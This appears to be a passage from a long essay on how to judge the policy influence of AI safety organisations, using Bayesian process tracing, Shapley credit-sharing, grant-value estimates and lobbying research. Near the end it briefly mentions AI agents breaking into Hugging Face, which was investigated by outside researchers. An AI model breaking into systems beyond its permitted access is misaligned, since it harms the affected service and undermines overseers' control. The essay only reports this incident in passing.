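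Now suppose we find the memo instead, and judge that we were ten times more likely to find it if the briefing had an effect than if it didn't. The odds rise from 0.43 to 4.3, and the probability to about 81%.

To work out what missing evidence means, we need the separate chances as well as the ratio between them:

| Evidence | Chance if the briefing changed the policy | Chance if it did not | Belief if we find it | Belief if we look and don't |
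|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 90% | 45% | 46% | 7% |
| Memo naming the briefing | 20% | 2% | 81% | 26% |

Shared wording is a hoop test here. Finding it moderately supports the claim that the organisation made the difference, but not finding it almost rules the claim out. The missing memo only lowers the probability we give the claim from 30% to 26%.

If we found both pieces of evidence and they were independent, we could multiply their ratios and reach about 90%. A memo that only quoted the shared wording would add much less. Ten newspaper articles based on the same press release are no better evidence than one.

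People can also disagree about the starting belief. A sceptic who began at 10% would reach 18% after seeing the shared wording, while a supporter who began at 60% would reach 75%, leaving them further apart. The memo would bring them to 53% and 94%. Arguments about influence can go on for years when all the evidence is of the weaker kind, which is roughly what has happened with Bletchley.

To do the arithmetic, people have to say how surprising the evidence would be if they were wrong, though their guesses may still be inaccurate. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* points out that the method can explain how and why a cause had an effect but cannot estimate the net effect. We might become 90% sure that a briefing changed a policy and still not know whether the change was large.

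### CeSIA's eleven citations

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs CeSIA, writes in his CV that the final report of the consultation before the Paris summit cited CeSIA 11 times. Whether those citations show influence on the French government depends on who wrote the report.

*Consultations ahead of the AI Summit* lists five organisations that coordinated the consultation, of which only the French Digital Council was a state advisory body. The Future Society led the part for experts, according to its *Citizens and Experts Unite*. It is itself a policy organisation, and it helped CeSIA launch the red lines campaign in September 2025. The citations therefore mainly show that a like-minded organisation found CeSIA's work useful.

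For CeSIA to have changed French policy through the consultation, the consultation's report had to draw on its ideas, the summit's organisers had to take those ideas from the report, and the organisers then had to do something they would not otherwise have done. Eleven citations are decent evidence that the report drew on CeSIA's ideas, but almost none that the organisers took them from the report or acted differently as a result. A report on AI governance written for a Paris summit would probably have cited the main French AI safety organisation anyway. It would help to know what the citations were for and how often the report cited others.

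The later steps look weak. The experts wanted clear thresholds for oversight and a report card on companies' commitments. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and companies did not present their safety frameworks at the summit. Anne Bouverot, the president's envoy, thanked the participants and welcomed their call for action because action was the summit's purpose, but she made no commitments in her reply.

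A few outcomes could look like successes for the consultation even if it didn't cause them. For example, the consultation asked for an international scientific panel on AI risks, and the *International AI Safety Report* was ready for the Paris summit. But RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* notes that governments had started that project at Bletchley, so the consultation cannot have caused it.

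CeSIA's claim about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more promising. According to Segerie's CV, the final draft included CeSIA's recommendations "verbatim". *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, CeSIA's appeal to funders, describes the recommendations as "integrated" into the code, and *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, a CeSIA job advertisement, describes its contributions as "incorporated". The CV's claim is the strongest and the easiest to check, but none of the three documents gives the recommendations themselves.

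CeSIA could settle much of this by publishing its submission. If a distinctive sentence in its comments was missing from the draft it reviewed but appeared in the next one, that would be strong evidence that CeSIA supplied the wording, although any of the hundreds of other contributors might have proposed the same sentence. The sentence might also be unimportant, since the code still lets developers set their own risk thresholds.

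### Other claims of impact

GovAI's annual report for 2023 mostly lists work it did, such as memos to British policymakers, and the list would be nearly as long if ministers had ignored all of that work. The secondments to government are better evidence of influence, because a department had to agree to them, but they too show access more than effect on policy.

CLTR says it contributed to *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The claim meets the obvious conditions for being true, since CLTR had access at the right time and the published text covers the subjects it says it worked on. A draft marked up with CLTR's changes would confirm the contribution.

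Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, similarly says in *The AI Action Summit* that its guidelines informed a pledge on workers' rights that companies made in Paris. The pledge covers training and privacy, which almost any text on AI and work would mention. It also covers the people who label and check data for AI systems, a subject on which Partnership on AI had published guidelines. The inclusion of these workers is better evidence of its influence because fewer organisations would have thought to ask for it, though trade unions and researchers might have done so too.

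The weakest claim of influence is that someone asked for an organisation's views. AI Forum New Zealand, an industry group, says in *Shaping Global AI Safety* that it was one of only 80 organisations invited to contribute to the 2025 international safety report. The invitation suggests that the report's organisers thought the group worth hearing, but they sent it before reading the group's comments, so it cannot be evidence that the comments had any effect. The process was confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they did.

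### Can three organisations all claim the same institute?

Institut Montaigne, CeSIA and CFG had all asked for something like France's INESIA, so each could claim credit for it in an annual report. Even if every claim were honest, adding them together could give a misleading total.

Suppose a government creates an institute after three organisations have campaigned for it. If any one campaign would have been enough, removing one would have changed nothing, so no organisation made the difference individually, although together they did. If the government would only have acted under pressure from all three, each can truthfully say that the institute would not exist without it, and a funder who added up the claims in their annual reports would count the same institute three times.

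The Shapley value is a standard way to divide credit in game theory. Each participant is credited with the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every possible order of joining. In both of these cases, each organisation gets a third of the credit.

The result changes if the minister counts as a participant, as she should, since nobody else can create the institute. If creating it requires her and any one of the three organisations, she gets three-quarters of the credit and each organisation gets a twelfth. In real cases, though, nobody knows which combinations of participants would have been enough.

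Joint campaigns make it harder to judge one organisation's influence. On 9 July CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the president of the European Commission. They were joined by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains that they wanted the EU to apply the Act to general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, have models evaluated and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If it fines a developer next year, all seven organisations will have some claim to credit, but the Commission might have done so anyway because enforcing the Act is its job.

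Organisations can also be right to work together even though it makes each one's effect harder to measure. A funder who insisted on separate credit might discourage them from signing a joint letter that would be more effective with seven signatories.

### Bringing a decision forward

An organisation may also have sped up a decision that would have been made anyway. If a government would have created the institute a year later without the organisation's influence, the organisation deserves credit only for the extra year of the institute's work and any lasting effect on its design.

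To judge whether an organisation influenced a government's decision to create an AI safety institute, a researcher would look for signs that the government was already moving towards one. A budget line, an existing team of officials or a promise to other countries makes it more likely that the government would have created the institute anyway. France and Australia had both joined the international network of safety institutes before they had institutes of their own under that name, so campaigners there probably affected the timing or design of the institutes more than the decision to create them.

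A year's head start can still be valuable. If Britain had not already had a testing institute, it might well have created one after the break-ins of 2026. But it would have been hiring its first researchers when Andy Burnham needed advice. The actual institute already had staff, tests and access to companies' models.

CeSIA addresses this question unusually directly in its appeal to funders, where it says that other organisations active at the UN had told it they would not work on red lines. If that is right, the campaign was unlikely to happen without CeSIA. But the appeal also lists people from The Future Society and the Simon Institute as advisers and partners, so others were at least willing to help.

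### What an outside assessment would need

The fullest assessment of ControlAI's parliamentary work, by lgonza and a co-author, was not independent. It also mainly counted meetings and signatures, and we can't tell from those what the government would have done without that work.

Open Philanthropy's grant to CLTR suggests that a funder with a long interest in the field thought CLTR's work was worthwhile. The grant is weak evidence that CLTR had changed any particular policy, because a funder may back an organisation for its staff or its prospects.

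Evaluators in other fields have gone further. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes contribution tracing, in which evaluators use explicit criteria to collect evidence and to state their confidence in a claim, and gives the example of a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. An evaluator could do the same for an AI policy organisation, starting with a narrow claim such as "our comments changed the section on reporting". She would write down what evidence she would expect if the claim were true and if it were false, then interview officials, including some who had opposed the change. Agreeing on the tests beforehand matters because an evaluator who looks only for favourable evidence may never check whether the policy predated the organisation's advice.

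Organisations can help by stating in advance what they hope to achieve. CeSIA did this for its red lines campaign, setting out seven levels of success, from a better understanding of the problem to a UN resolution starting negotiations by the end of 2026. It also said what it would do if no country agreed to lead. The upper levels are specific enough to tell whether the campaign missed them, and the appeal by 22 leaders in September 2026 fell well short of the UN resolution CeSIA had planned for that month. The lower levels are too easy to reach. CeSIA could meet the first by documenting its own work, and the second requires only that important policymakers become more aware of AI risks, which would surely have happened in 2026 without the campaign.

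### What research on think tanks has found

Political scientists have had the same difficulty with think tanks in general. In *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), Donald Abelson compared American and Canadian think tanks and warned that press coverage and appearances before legislators show an organisation's visibility rather than its influence. He argued that influence varies with the stage of policymaking. One think tank may be good at getting a subject discussed, while another, much less famous, helps officials work out the details. A single ranking of the most influential think tanks would hide this difference.

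In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), Andrew Rich studied how American think tanks had multiplied and become more ideological. He found that experts had the best chance of shaping a policy early, before politicians had committed themselves. Later in a debate, when the press was paying attention, politicians mostly used research to defend positions they already held. Many think tanks nevertheless put their effort into this later stage, when they were easier to notice.

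If AI policy works the same way, summit week is a poor place to look for influence. A newspaper quotation or a full room at a side event is easy to report to donors, but a technical memo from the previous year may have mattered more. An investigation could start with CLTR's 2022 proposals to the British government, if the department that received them still has them and somebody can find out who read them.

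## Do more money and more staff bring more influence?

Policy organisations regularly tell donors that they could achieve more with another person or two. Tom David, a French AI specialist who had worked at Institut Montaigne, made this case in September 2024, almost five months before the Paris summit. His request, *Hiring AI policy collaborators to prepare France AI Action Summit*, sought six months' pay for two collaborators. A colleague posted it on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to fund. With their help, David expected to answer more requests, write more articles and stop missing important opportunities for lack of time.

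He had good experience for judging this. He had contributed to Institut Montaigne's 2023 paper on safe AI, co-founded PRISM Eval, which tests the safety of AI models, and attended the Seoul summit. He also said that a later Institut Montaigne paper had led to the creation of a French AI safety institute. This second claim is harder to accept, because several organisations had asked for such a body and France had its own reasons to want one.

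David put the costs in a separate spreadsheet. It is unclear whether anyone paid for the two posts. His Manifund profile, *Tom David*, lists only one donation, of $1,300 for a trip to San Francisco, but another funder was considering the larger request, and a grant could have gone through the colleague who posted it. David called the San Francisco trip extremely valuable, partly for his work on the summit, but said confidentiality prevented him from describing the meetings.

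He later co-founded the GPAI Policy Lab, a French organisation that works on the security of general-purpose AI and on international cooperation. He runs it and is also an appointed expert on the EU's AI Scientific Panel, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*. Within about two years, he had a larger organisation and an official advisory role. His later roles don't show whether two assistants would have changed anything in Paris.

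### What other applicants wanted to buy

CeSIA was also raising money in 2024, though for its general work rather than specifically for the summit. It had raised $150,000 of its one-year budget of $338,000. Salaries for the equivalent of six full-time staff would cost $212,000, or about $35,000 each. Research grants, internships and events would cost $74,000, and offices, travel and computing $52,000.

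By December 2025 CeSIA was asking for at least $150,000 for the first half of 2026 to turn its red lines campaign into an international agreement, and it put the cost of a full year at about $400,000. The smaller sum would pay for the two people leading the work, two or three trips to UN offices, an event in New Delhi, advice from professional lobbyists and a workshop where AI companies would try to agree on common danger thresholds. CeSIA said, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic had set different limits on how far AI could speed up AI research, fivefold at one and twofold at the other.

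AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024, had a narrower plan for New Delhi. In *AI Crisis Convening at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, it sought $60,000 for a closed meeting of officials and experts on how governments should respond together to an AI emergency, followed by two or three calls and a short memo. It sought another $40,000 towards a reception to mark the new *International AI Safety Report*, co-hosted with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research centre Mila. The project had reached the full $100,000 by the end of January.

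The next table sets these requests beside two others from Manifund's *Global catastrophic risks*, a list of projects on the site.

| Applicant | What the money was for | Sum sought | Raised at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| David, September 2024 | Two collaborators for six months | In a separate budget | No grant recorded |
| CeSIA, 2024 | A year's staff, events and offices | $338,000 | $150,000 |
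| CeSIA, December 2025 | Diplomacy on red lines | $150,000 to $400,000 | Nothing on Manifund, nine days before closing |
| AI Safety Asia, January 2026 | A meeting, follow-up and a reception | $60,000 to $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Safe AI Germany, February 2026 | Bringing German specialists into AI safety | $156,000 | $560 |
| Evitable, February 2026 | Organising the public against a race to superintelligence | $1.5 million | $5,280 |

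These figures are a poor guide to how much money an organisation had, because larger donors mostly give elsewhere and several of the requests were still open. For example, on 9 December the grant adviser Longview Philanthropy had recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, but no money had arrived by the time of the appeal. The $150,000 was meant to cover the gap.

AI Safety Asia said it would count the project a success if governments or institutions were helping to design three or four proposals and a senior decision-maker had backed at least one of them. These criteria can be checked and are a much better measure than attendance, although "backed" could mean anything from funding a proposal to sending a supportive email.

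### Money often arrives after the decisions

Two six-month posts provide twelve person-months of work. If both hires start two months before a summit, they will have done only four person-months by the time it opens.

Even four person-months is too high an estimate if the aim is to change the declaration. The European Commission showed national officials a draft of the Paris statement on 14 January 2025. Two people who started work on 10 December would have had five weeks before that, including Christmas, or slightly more than two person-months between them. They would also have needed briefing and introductions from David, who was already short of time.

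Recruitment makes the schedule tighter. French professionals often have to give three months' notice, so if a donor had agreed to pay in mid-October, a new hire might not have started until mid-January. David may have had candidates who could start immediately. An organisation that has to advertise the job, interview people and wait for the new hire to work out their notice would probably need to begin about a year before the summit.

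The other eight person-months need not be wasted. After Paris, two extra people could have:

- asked companies why they had not presented their Seoul safety frameworks at the summit;
- commented on the EU's code of practice, whose authors were still revising it that spring;
- offered technical help to INESIA, the new French institute, which had not yet published a programme;
- approached officials in India, the next host.

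Because the code of practice was connected to a law, David's collaborators might have done more good in the four months after the summit than in the two before it. But they would have had to plan for that, and people whose contracts end in June start looking for other jobs in the spring.

A donor also has to consider what other donors will do. David said that if he found money elsewhere, he would use the Manifund grant to hire more people or keep the same team for another six months. So a donor who thought she was paying for work before the summit might have paid for work after it. Because money is fungible in this way, the effect of an additional grant is hard to trace even when the accounts are public.

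CeSIA had very little time. Its Manifund appeal closed on 3 January 2026, the workshop with companies was due in Singapore that month, and the New Delhi summit opened on 16 February. "You are buying speed to match the 2026 window," it told donors. During the appeal, CeSIA also changed its goal for the June meeting of the G7, a group of rich democracies that France chaired that year. In early December it wanted to assemble a group of countries in favour of red lines, or to get companies to be more open about the risks they considered unacceptable. About three weeks later, it wanted the G7 to promise to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in AI development if something went badly wrong. The new goal may well have been better, but a diplomat usually has to consult several ministries about a request, and CeSIA had left itself less than six months to get an answer from seven governments.

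CeSIA advertised three more jobs that spring: a head of policy analysis, a head of communications and an assistant to the leadership. Applications closed on 22 May, too late for the new staff to have much influence on the G7. But CeSIA was now planning for the next 18 months, in which it aimed to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones. Someone who started in September 2026 would have nine months to work before the Geneva summit opened.

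### What might a grant be worth?

A funder can at least write down what she would have to believe for a grant to be worthwhile. The simplest version is:

value of the grant = change in the probability of the policy × value of the policy per year × years it lasts

The change in probability is the chance that a government adopts the policy if the grant is made, minus the chance if it is not. Suppose a donor is considering giving $150,000 to an organisation that wants a government to create a testing institute. All the numbers below are invented.

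| | Cautious | Middle | Hopeful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in probability | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points |
| Value per year | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Years it lasts | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Value of the grant | $1,000 | $300,000 | $50 million |

The optimistic estimate is 50,000 times the cautious one, although none of the individual guesses behind them is absurd. The donor gets back twice what she gives under the middle estimate and loses more than 99% of it under the cautious one.

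The change in probability is the hardest term to estimate. Researchers can sometimes become confident that an organisation contributed to a decision, but they can rarely measure how much it contributed. The donor in the middle case breaks even if her grant raises the chance of an institute by half a percentage point. No method yet applied to AI policy could distinguish an increase of that size from an increase of a tenth of a point.

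The value per year depends partly on beliefs about AI that have nothing to do with the organisation. A funder may value a testing institute at billions of dollars a year if they think it makes a deadly pandemic or an AI escaping human control even slightly less likely, or at close to zero if they think it would only repeat the companies' own tests. Two funders could therefore disagree about the grant even if they agreed on every fact about the applicant.

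We know slightly more about how long policies last. Britain's institute has survived two changes of prime minister and a new name. The host of the next summit, nine months after Seoul, gave little attention to the promise made there to publish safety frameworks. If a campaign only brings a decision forward, the formula should count only the time gained.

Policy changes that are easier to win also tend to matter less. An extra phrase in a summit declaration is fairly easy to win, but it changes little and is soon forgotten. Passing a licensing law is very unlikely, though its effects might matter for decades. A funder who combines the probability of winning the phrase with the value of the law will greatly overestimate the expected impact of her grant.

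A grant can also do harm. If the campaign has a 90% chance of raising the probability of an institute by 1 percentage point, and a 10% chance of annoying the minister and lowering the probability by 5 points, the average effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points. That is still positive, but below the 0.5 points at which the donor in the middle case breaks even.

The formula is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for producing an answer, because a total of $50 million doesn't show where two funders disagree. If they find that they differ mostly about the change in probability, they can ask the applicant which official she expects to persuade and when that official has to decide.

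### What research on lobbying found

Political scientists have much better data on lobbying in Washington than on AI summits. The best-known study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues. They took a random sample of 98 issues that people were lobbying about, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed each issue from 1999 to see what the government did over the next two to four years.

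On roughly 60% of the issues, policy did not change. Baumgartner and his colleagues compared the resources of opposing sides with the result. The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time, as did the side that gave more in campaign contributions. But the side with more allies among senior officials won in more than three-quarters of cases.

Amy McKay reached a similar result with older data. For *Buying Policy?* (2012), she used interviews with 776 Washington lobbyists who had worked on 77 proposals in agriculture, energy, health and labour policy in the late 1970s and early 1980s. She found little relationship between an organisation's financial resources and its success. Money was correlated with certain tactics and traits, some of which were correlated with success, so it may have helped indirectly.

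The results sound odd, because companies would hardly keep paying lobbyists who achieved nothing. Several things could explain them.

When one side hires more lobbyists, its opponents have a reason to do the same, and each side may prevent the other from gaining. A study that compares the two sides will then find that money makes little difference, even though either would lose if it stopped spending. Baumgartner and his colleagues also found that the richest lobbyists in Washington were often allied with some of the poorest, since a rich company and a poor charity might want the same thing.

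Existing policy has a big advantage too. A bill can fail in committee, in either chamber or by presidential veto, and its opponents need to stop it only once. In *Negative Lobbying and Policy Outcomes* (2012), McKay estimated that it took about three and a half lobbyists in favour of a proposal to offset one against it. The ratio probably differs for AI, but if it held, safety organisations that wanted a new law would need about 35 lobbyists to offset ten opposing it from the industry.

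Existing policy is difficult to change, even with rich supporters, and this helps safety organisations when they are defending it. In 2025 Republican leaders in Congress, with support from much of the AI industry, tried to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Safety organisations had opposed it, but so had state attorneys general, several Republican governors and children's groups, the kind of mixed coalition that Baumgartner and his colleagues described.

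Money can help people get meetings with policymakers. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), reports an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters of a bill. Offices provided a member of Congress or chief of staff 2.4% of the time when the group described the supporters as constituents, and 12.5% of the time when it described them as donors. This is strong evidence on access because the researchers randomly assigned the descriptions, but they did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

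Connections are also valuable, and money can't create them quickly. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their income when that senator left office. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the relationship. The fall in income reflects how much clients valued the relationship, not how much it changed policy, but it still suggests that two new graduates will add less influence than one person whom officials already trust.

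None of this research closely matches the situation of a small organisation in Paris. The Washington lobbies already had offices, lawyers and years of contacts, and the studies mostly compare well-resourced lobbies with even better-resourced ones. A policy organisation may gain far more from its first specialist than from its twentieth. The example of Nitarshan Rajkumar, once the only frontier AI specialist in Britain's technology department, is consistent with this. But he was an official, and no grant to an outside organisation would have bought the same position.

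The studies may also miss the most effective spending. If a legislator doesn't write a bill because she fears a rich opponent, researchers have no dispute to sample. The same is true if a poor organisation never starts lobbying on an issue. So the evidence counts against the idea that a bigger budget wins arguments, but money may still affect which arguments take place.

### When donors pay for the policy itself

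Donors can also offer to pay for what they want a government to create. The clearest example from the summits is Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI that France helped to launch in Paris. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that the first $400 million came from the French government, other countries, companies and philanthropic organisations, and that the founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Google and Salesforce were among the main corporate backers.

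Another backer was the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Its chief executive, Martin Tisné, was also France's special envoy for public-interest AI at the summit. He could therefore work on the idea as both a funder and a representative of the host, which gave the AI Collaborative an unusually strong position for a policy organisation at a summit.

The example is less encouraging for small applicants. The initial sum was more than 2,500 times what CeSIA wanted for half a year, and the foundation fit the agenda of a host already promoting public-interest AI. Critics of the Horizon fellowships in Washington objected that a donor who pays for public work influences which work gets done. The same objection could be made here, although France did announce Tisné's role.

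A donor could pay for an independent laboratory to test frontier models, and governments might use the results. But only a legislature can create the power to make a company hand over its models.

### How much money and how many people are there?

The field is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers worldwide, around 500 of them in non-technical work, which includes governance. The estimate is rough because he built it from lists of organisations, and it leaves out most people working on existing harms such as discrimination.

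Digital-rights groups mostly draw on other donors, and their grants can be modest. The European AI & Society Fund raised €10 million from 18 partners in 18 months to support public-interest groups in Europe, according to its announcement *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Its *Grantee Database* lists a two-year grant of €120,000 to European Digital Rights in January 2026. That is €5,000 a month, roughly enough for one employee. The group is expected to use the grant to monitor how EU countries enforce the AI Act, support complaints and lawsuits, and campaign against the use of experimental AI on minorities.

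Much larger sums may be coming. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, forecast that people who had made money from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The forecast assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned, and nobody has promised the money.

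It also covers giving of every kind, and most of it could go to hospitals, universities or malaria nets. But even 1% would give AI governance $400 million a year, or about $800,000 for each of the 500 people in McAleese's estimate. Organisations couldn't spend that much sensibly without many more people, and it takes years to train someone who understands both frontier AI and how a ministry works.

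Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts spending on American elections by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million before the November midterms. That would fund CeSIA's red lines campaign, at $400,000 a year, for 450 years. Much of the industry's money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on an election provided they don't coordinate with candidates.

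The Campaign Legal Center, an American non-profit that wants tighter limits on such spending, argues that companies tend to get the policies they pay for. But its $180 million total includes money spent on opposing sides, much as the research on lobbying would suggest. Anthropic, whose donations are part of that total, announced $20 million in February 2026 for Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed Leading the Future, which opposes separate AI rules in each state.

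The election results don't show whether the money worked. Democrats won both houses, but the Campaign Legal Center says the industry supported sympathetic candidates of either party. A researcher would have to compare individual races and then see how the winners voted in office. Even that could mislead, because donors like to back candidates who would win anyway.

Spending on elections could still have more effect than ordinary lobbying. It can help decide who holds office, and a legislator who has watched a super PAC attack a colleague may be more careful about the same issue afterwards. American tax law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates, so safety campaigners need separate organisations for election spending, and donors willing to give without a tax deduction.

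### The problems that come with growth

Finding people is often harder than finding money. In 2024 CeSIA, which was recruiting for a policy job, told donors that few candidates for such jobs were both "deeply knowledgeable about the subject and well-connected". SaferAI, another French organisation concerned with extreme risks, also wanted a French speaker who could work with government. According to SaferAI's *Head of Policy*, one purpose of the job was to make sure that the Paris summit covered safety adequately. David was looking for his two collaborators as well. If donors had paid for all these posts, the three employers might have competed for the same few people and raised salaries more than the amount of work done.

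Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked on CeSIA's funding page why such a small, new organisation was attempting advocacy, research and training at once. Florent Berthet, CeSIA's head of operations, replied that the three supported one another, because training brought in volunteers and technical projects introduced CeSIA to public bodies that might later want policy advice. He accepted that it might have to drop some activities. Both had a point. CeSIA's tests of chatbot safeguards gave it something to show officials, but in 2024 it had not yet hired the person who would do most of the talking to them.

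A growing organisation can become more dependent on one funder. Longview recommended a two-year, $2 million grant for CeSIA, which would provide $1 million a year, about three times CeSIA's whole budget in 2024. An organisation that uses such a grant to hire staff has to replace the money after two years or dismiss people. Its director may also hesitate to publish work the funder would dislike, even if the funder never asks her to hold back.

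The source of the money is also a problem for organisations that work on frontier AI. Several major donors have owned shares in AI companies, and the $40 billion in Berger's forecast would come from people who got rich from such companies. Redwood Research, one of the groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. A serious accident might lower share prices and leave donors with less to give just when governments wanted more outside experts.

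Redwood is also a good argument for funding an organisation's general running costs. It had built up a team of researchers before anyone knew about the break-in, so it could start work within weeks. A government or funder that began recruiting in July could not have had an investigation ready in August, when Redwood and METR published their findings. General funding makes this kind of preparation possible, although donors may see few results for several years.

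Money also attracts hostile attention. Politico's 2023 reports on effective altruism were an early example. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it and asked about their funding. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small group that had campaigned for a Californian AI safety law, called this intimidation. Jason Kwon of OpenAI answered that Encode had intervened in the case in support of Musk, and that it was fair to ask who was behind it. The disputes over ControlAI's bill and Jacob Coxon's resignation followed in 2026.

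As critics say, a few of these donors support a large share of the organisations warning about extreme risks. A minister who hears the same advice from five groups may not realise that one foundation funds them all. The groups can reply that they often disagree with one another, that many of their main funders publish their grants, and that the AI industry spends far more. Those replies are mostly fair, but an organisation can still depend on its donors even if its opponents have more money.

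An organisation can reduce the risk by taking money from several kinds of donor and publishing who they are. But each funder requires its own application and reports, so a group with five employees may spend much of one person's time on paperwork. Pooled funds such as the European AI & Society Fund reduce this work because many donors contribute and the organisation reports to one body. The grants are small, though, and a group that relied only on the fund would still depend on one main funder.
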